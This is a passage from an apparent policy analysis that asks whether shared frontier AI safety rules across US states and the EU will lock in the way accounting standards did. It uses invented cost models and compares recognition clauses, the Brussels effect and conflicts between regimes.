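Schwab and colleagues conclude that these governments agree on the form of AI rules but not on their legal force. Sixteen of them have taken up most of the subjects in the template, but usually in non-binding guidance or strategies. Binding duties tend to fall on companies that use AI, through regulators that already supervised them. If a bank's AI system fails, for example, the bank might have to tell its banking supervisor, while the foreign developer of the underlying model has no duty to report the failure to anyone.

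The survey is a working paper, and counting provisions gives a broad duty the same weight as a narrow one. But 16 jurisdictions have provisions and none outside the EU has a binding evaluation duty, a gap too wide for the counting method to explain. The gap also matches these governments' position, since they must regulate models built abroad by companies they can neither license nor tax. Kenya and Nigeria are still drafting duties on model providers that are among the most demanding in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

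## Does the accounting case carry over to frontier AI rules?

Writers on AI policy have often borrowed from accounting, mostly to design better disclosures or audits. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2025) recalls that the AI Disclosures Project, which he co-directs, drew on American financial reporting from the start. In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, he imagined accounting standards that told companies to report their true financial condition without defining it. The framework template works in much the same way. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that AI auditors be overseen by a body modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American listed companies.

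No published work appears to use the failed convergence of IFRS and US GAAP to test whether shared AI rules will last. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) looks for lessons in nanomaterials, European environmental data, telecommunications and the web instead. Nobody has yet checked or challenged the comparison that follows.

### When a jurisdiction joins

The lock-in model can be restated in yearly terms. Let *b* be the yearly gain from matching other jurisdictions, *C* the one-time cost of switching, *n* the number of years over which a government spreads that cost, and *d* the yearly value it places on the control it would lose. It joins the shared rule if

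*b* > *C* ÷ *n* + *d*

This example uses two jurisdictions and invented numbers. The small one has 100 regulated companies, 80 of which do business abroad. The large one has 5,000 regulated companies, 500 of which do. A shared rule would save each company with foreign business $0.5 million a year, but every company would have to pay $1 million once to convert. Both governments spread the conversion cost over ten years. The small one values control over its own rules at $5 million a year, and the large one values it at $100 million.

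| $ million a year (invented) | Small jurisdiction | Large jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from matching | 80 × 0.5 = 40 | 500 × 0.5 = 250 |
| Switching cost | 100 × 1 ÷ 10 = 10 | 5,000 × 1 ÷ 10 = 500 |
| Lost control | 5 | 100 |
| Net result | +25 | −350 |

The small jurisdiction joins, but the large one stays out. The large one would gain more in total, but nine in ten of its companies would pay to convert and get no benefit, which is roughly what small American companies complained about in 2012. It would stay out even if it placed no value on control. A very patient government might join, but only if it spread the cost over at least 34 years.

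Size matters here mainly because large economies tend to have many companies that trade only at home. If all 5,000 companies did business abroad, the gain would be $2,500 million a year and the large jurisdiction would join easily. Nearly all frontier AI developers sell abroad, so the accounting result can't be assumed to apply to AI rules.

### Six differences between the cases

| Factor | Accounting | Frontier AI in 2026 |
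|---|---|---|
| Age of the domestic rules | Several decades | First duties in August 2025 |
| References in other laws and contracts | Tax law, loans, utility regulation | Few |
| Regulated companies | About 12,000 SEC registrants | A handful of developers |
| Joint standard-setter | Two boards working together | None |
| Technical change | Slow enough for ten-year projects | New models within months |
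| Who bears the harm of weak rules | Mostly a company's own investors | Possibly people anywhere |

New rules are easier to change than established ones. New York rewrote much of the RAISE Act before any developer had to comply. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, one amendment defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* adds that the amendments narrowed differences between the two laws that had raised fears of a compliance patchwork. The rewrite mostly took drafting time, whereas a similar change in 2030 would disrupt working compliance systems.

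Other laws, such as the tax rule on LIFO, made US GAAP much harder to change. No comparable law seems to depend on what a safety framework contains. Europe does have more laws related to its AI rules than the United States has. Nannini and colleagues list data protection, cybersecurity and product liability among the areas where providers of AI agents have separate duties. But these duties apply alongside the AI Act, so most of them would stay the same if the Act's rules on frameworks changed.

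Contracts could still come to depend on AI standards, as they did on accounting standards. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, and want insurers to know whether they may exclude AI risks. If insurance policies came to require an audit against a named standard, a government that replaced the standard would force companies to renegotiate their policies, much as American borrowers would have had to renegotiate their loans if IFRS had replaced US GAAP.

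The number of regulated companies is small and will probably stay that way for some time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These are counts of models, and one developer may own several. Small domestic companies helped keep IFRS out of the United States, but small AI companies have little reason to resist a framework law that exempts them from most of its duties.

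No organization is responsible for keeping AI rules aligned. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes much of their resemblance to people who worked on more than one text. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the report on AI policy that California's governor commissioned.

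Personal ties can produce similar first drafts, but they don't oblige anyone to keep the texts alike. If California changed its definition of a catastrophe, no procedure would require Illinois to consider following. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) finds significant ambiguity about what should be standardised, when, and by whom. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) proposes a permanent board to keep auditing methods up to date. Even such a board might not keep the rules alike, since the FASB and IASB had promised to stay compatible and the FASB still changed its segment rule alone.

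Brundage and colleagues warn that the findings of an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Fast technical change shortens *n* in the joining condition. A government that expects to rewrite a rule after three years must recover the cost of joining within three years instead of ten, so it has less reason to join. It also has more chances to leave, because its developers will have to rebuild their systems at each rewrite anyway.

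California's law addresses part of this problem. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers, but it cannot make the changes itself. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law "lacks updateability" and that a federal law should let agencies set standards. An outdated rule could persist simply because the legislature has other business. That would look like lock-in from outside, but the rule would be easy to change.

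The last factor is the best reason to expect more pressure for common rules in AI than there was in accounting. Misleading accounts mainly hurt investors in the company, who can demand a higher return or put their money elsewhere. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could kill people in countries that had no say over its release. A government that tightens its rules gets only part of the benefit, so it has reason to want other governments to tighten theirs. But most of the countries at risk have no frontier developer and little leverage over those that do. The large jurisdictions with leverage may also value control highly, because they see the same models as important to their security.

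To see how these differences affect lock-in, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a large jurisdiction has eight developers, all selling abroad. Matching foreign rules would save each developer $5 million a year, and converting would cost each $10 million once. If leaving costs as much as joining, a jurisdiction that has adopted the shared rule leaves it when *d* > *b* + *C* ÷ *n*.

| $ million a year (invented) | Accounting, large jurisdiction | Frontier AI, large jurisdiction |
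|---|---|---|
| Gain from matching | 250 | 40 |
| Switching cost over ten years | 500 | 8 |
| Outsider joins if it values control at less than | Never joins | 32 |
| Member leaves if it values control at more than | 750 | 48 |

In the accounting column, a jurisdiction that values control at anything up to $750 million a year stays where it is, inside or outside. In the AI column, it stays put only if it values control at between $32 million and $48 million a year. The amounts themselves are not meaningful, but the contrast follows from the facts above about AI rules. Few companies would have to convert, nearly all of them would gain from matching, and few other laws depend on the rule. Because switching is cheap, a large jurisdiction can easily adopt the template and almost as easily leave it.

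### Meeting the stricter rule

For a company, obeying two accounting rules is very different from obeying two AI rules. The carmaker in the earlier example can prepare two sets of accounts, but no single profit figure satisfies both rules, and neither rule is stricter.

AI duties mostly set minimums. If two regimes require different minimum hours of testing, a developer that meets the higher minimum satisfies both. If one requires incident reports within 15 days and the other within 72 hours, a developer that always reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. If the regimes cover different events, the developer can send each one the reports it requires. This adds work, but the developer can still comply with both regimes.

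Some accounting rules also work this way. A bank could ignore the EU's carve-out on hedge accounting and satisfy both versions, and a company using IFRS could choose to disclose the segment expenses that the FASB now requires. Both departures caused little trouble. This suggests that a jurisdiction can more easily set its own rules when those rules are minimums, as most AI rules are.

#### The Brussels effect

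The "Brussels effect", a term coined by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, is the spread of European rules abroad. It is de facto when companies follow the EU's rule everywhere because one practice is cheaper than two, and de jure when other governments copy the rule into their own law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examines both forms for AI.

A company will follow the stricter rule everywhere if doing so costs less than keeping separate practices. The answer depends on the duty:

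| Duty | Cost of a separate practice for each market | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Very high, since a thief needs only one copy | Same everywhere |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | High, since the model is the same | Same everywhere |
| Release date | Low | May differ |
| Reports to regulators and the public | Low | May differ |

Governments have less reason to make their laws uniform where practice is already uniform. If developers protect their weights to a European standard in every country, California gets the benefit without writing that standard into its own law. In the invented AI example, suppose matching laws then saved each developer $1 million a year instead of $5 million. The total gain would fall from $40 million to $8 million, which equals the yearly cost of switching. An outsider that valued control at all would stay out, and a member would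 leave if it valued control at more than $16 million.

Uniform company practice can therefore look like lock-in even when it depends on a single jurisdiction. If the EU relaxed its security requirement, developers could lower their protection everywhere, unless another law required the same level. Conversely, one large market could raise the level for everyone without the others changing their laws.

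There is less evidence that governments are copying Europe. CSIS thinks a Brussels effect is unlikely to explain why AI laws resemble each other, because the first influential document was American. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a computing threshold that most state bills still use and that EU negotiators took as a benchmark. In CSIS's account, governments and companies influenced each other as they developed their rules.

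International technical standards could strengthen or weaken Europe's influence. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* gives examples of European machinery standards that became international ones. It also warns that a common international standard might be weaker than the EU's rule and so reduce the rule's effect abroad. Companies might welcome such a standard, because they want convergence to lower their costs, regardless of whose text is adopted. Medical technology companies, for example, lobbied for international convergence of the rules for their devices.

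### Where duties could conflict

A developer can't comply with two regimes by being strict if one requires what the other forbids. Such conflicts are most likely over publication and secrecy. California's SB 53, as recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), lets large developers redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with "any federal or state law".

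These exceptions should prevent most conflicts within the United States, but they don't mention foreign law. If a foreign authority ordered a developer to keep a danger threshold secret, the developer would have to show that one of the other exceptions applied, perhaps public safety. It often could, but probably not if the threshold would merely embarrass a foreign government.

A harder conflict over access could arise if the European Commission asked to test a model that the US government regarded as a military secret. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no examination by FINRA, the brokers' regulator, has ever produced information that was itself "a national security asset", but an examination of a frontier model might.

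CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who were not US citizens. This is a partial precedent for a conflict between American and European law. If a similar order covered the Commission's testers, the developer would break American law by giving them access and European law by refusing it. It could avoid this only by keeping the model out of Europe or persuading one of the governments to make an exception.

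Financial auditing offers a possible way around this. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting selected auditors see sensitive material on the developer's premises, under strict confidentiality, and publishing only their conclusions. An auditor with American security clearance could inspect the model and send the Commission a finding without the underlying details, but the Commission would have to trust an inspection it had not carried out.

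Such conflicts could increase the pressure for common rules, as the SEC's reconciliation requirement once did. Developers have less reason to demand a single regime as long as they can satisfy every regime by doing more.

### Recognition instead of uniform law

Recognition could save developers duplicate work without making the laws identical. SB 53 contains a narrow version, which works as follows:

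1. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document must have reporting standards for critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
2. A developer tells the Office that it intends to follow the federal document.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates California law.
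4. The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

California could designate a federal agency's rule that required reports of the same incidents within 72 hours, but it probably could not designate one that allowed 60 days. It could also designate a voluntary federal standard, because guidance documents count, and that standard would then bind any developer that chose to rely on it.

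The clause covers only incident reporting. Unless federal law overrode the state's, a developer would still have to write and publish the framework California requires, even if a federal agency had approved a stricter one. Other parts of SB 53 also leave room for federal rules. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must align them with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

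New York has a similar clause, also limited to incident reports. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that developers who use it must send the state copies of their federal paperwork. As in California, breaking the designated federal rule counts as breaking the state law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

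Illinois has a broader clause on equivalent federal rules than California or New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois agency must designate such rules, whereas California's office may choose whether to. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini reads the Illinois clause as requiring a federal standard to match the state's rules on catastrophic risk, independent audits and incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the federal audits must be at least as rigorous as those in Illinois. On Wilson Sonsini's reading, a federal law about incident reporting alone could replace the California and New York reporting duties but none of the Illinois ones.

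Under these clauses, the states have agreed to accept rules only from the federal government, which could override their laws anyway, whereas the SEC in 2007 accepted standards from an international board it did not control. Extending such a clause to the EU's Code would be difficult because California would gain stronger safeguards but lose the full public framework, which would make the two regimes hard to call equivalent.

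Some proposals would extend recognition through private bodies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a public commission license private organisations that set safety standards. Developers could volunteer for certification by one of these organisations and would receive legal protection for as long as they complied. The same organisation could work in several states. *Position* (2026) proposes a standard label covering bias, energy use and the origin of training data, which would serve as evidence of compliance across borders. The label would need to include other information to be useful for catastrophic risk.

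Recognition can help or hinder convergence, depending on whose rules a regulator recognises. In the first example, if foreign regulators accepted the small jurisdiction's own rules, its companies would each already get $0.4 million of the $0.5 million they would save by matching. Joining would then bring only another $8 million a year (80 × $0.1 million) at a cost of $15 million, so the jurisdiction would stay out. The SEC, by contrast, gave other countries a reason to adopt IFRS by recognising only the IASB's own text. The American state clauses could similarly favour federal rules, once there are some to recognise.

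Recognition would also be less secure than a shared law, as the SEC's 2025 warning showed. A developer that relied on it would have to be ready to comply with the state's own rule again if the state withdrew recognition.

### The best case for AI lock-in

Someone who believes in lock-in can reply that the American refusal to adopt IFRS is itself an example of it, because IFRS arrived too late. When the IASB began work in 2001, the United States already had a complete set of accounting rules, with contracts and tax law built around them. The framework template has no entrenched rival, so it may have less in common with IFRS than with US GAAP, which came first and survived years of pressure to replace it.

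The template also depends on documents that very few companies write. CSIS finds that largely the same developers, academics and campaign groups advised lawmakers in different jurisdictions. It also cites a 2025 Oxford study that found close agreement between company frameworks and the EU's Code. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation, according to ARI (2026). A government that wanted a different approach would need tests and expertise that exist mainly inside these companies. Faveri and colleagues warn that rule-makers who copy existing rules make matters simpler but also entrench those rules.

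Lock-in could explain some of the recent history of AI rules. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely. California's governor vetoed the bill, and none of the later state bills that CSIS compared revived the requirement. Lawmakers removed mandatory outside evaluation from drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The computing threshold in Executive Order 14110 outlived the order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states' template has "effectively become a national standard".

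Most of this history is better evidence of the companies' influence than of lock-in. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, a year before any American state had a framework law, so neither the veto nor the draft of SB 53 could have been an attempt to avoid the cost of leaving a template California had already adopted. The difference matters because a serious accident or an election could weaken the companies' influence, while a switching cost would remain. The computing threshold is better evidence of persistence, but a number is as easy to change as it is to copy, and the EU chose one a tenth as large.

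The Illinois law also brought back mandatory outside audits, so sharing a text with two larger states did not stop Illinois from going further. But the audit requirement is an addition to the template, so it doesn't show that a state could easily replace the template.

The duty to publish a framework might become permanent, but the contents could keep changing because the companies write them. Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version, with reasons for any material change, within 30 days. If a few developers changed their methods, whether to strengthen or weaken their safeguards, practice under all three state laws could change without any amendment.

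The federal government may already be departing from the template. In August 2026 ARI wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". CSIS, whose analysis runs to June, describes a mainly voluntary system in which five developers have agreed to let a federal centre test models before release. The extent of federal control is unclear, because the two accounts cover different months and ARI is campaigning for a federal statute. But if officials can stop a release without using anyone's framework, the largest jurisdiction has been able to try another approach despite the template.

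The comparison with US GAAP is the most persuasive part of the case for lock-in, though it supports only a forecast. In 2026, few people or organizations depend on the AI template in the ways that made US GAAP hard to leave. More could come to depend on it as the number of covered models grows, auditors build businesses around the Illinois law, and insurers write policies that refer to frameworks. Leaving the template might therefore be harder in 2037 than in 2027.

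### What would count as evidence

The two sides agree about many likely events, so most news about AI laws won't settle the argument. Some observations would be more useful than others:

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A large jurisdiction prefers another system, has the votes for it, and gives it up because leaving the template would cost too much | Strong support for lock-in |
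| A large jurisdiction replaces developer-written frameworks with licensing or government testing, and developers adapt at modest cost | Strong evidence against lock-in |
| More American states copy California's text | Little, since the joining condition already predicts it |
| A state adds audits or shortens a deadline | Little, since developers can meet the stricter rule |
| The template survives but no large jurisdiction wanted to replace it | Little, since governments may simply like it |

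The FASB's choice to keep the shared rule on goodwill settled little, because the reasons for a decision matter as much as the decision itself. A test of lock-in in AI rules would need cost estimates and public statements from before the vote that show what the government wanted and how much it expected departing from a shared rule to cost.

Demis Hassabis's proposal for an American testing body could eventually provide such a test of lock-in. If Congress made testing compulsory and left the framework duties in place, it would only be adding to the template. If it dropped the duty to write frameworks because official tests had made them unnecessary, and developers adjusted without great expense, that would be strong evidence against lock-in. If Congress wanted to drop the duty but kept it because auditors, insurers and foreign regulators had come to rely on the frameworks, that would be an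 example of lock-in.
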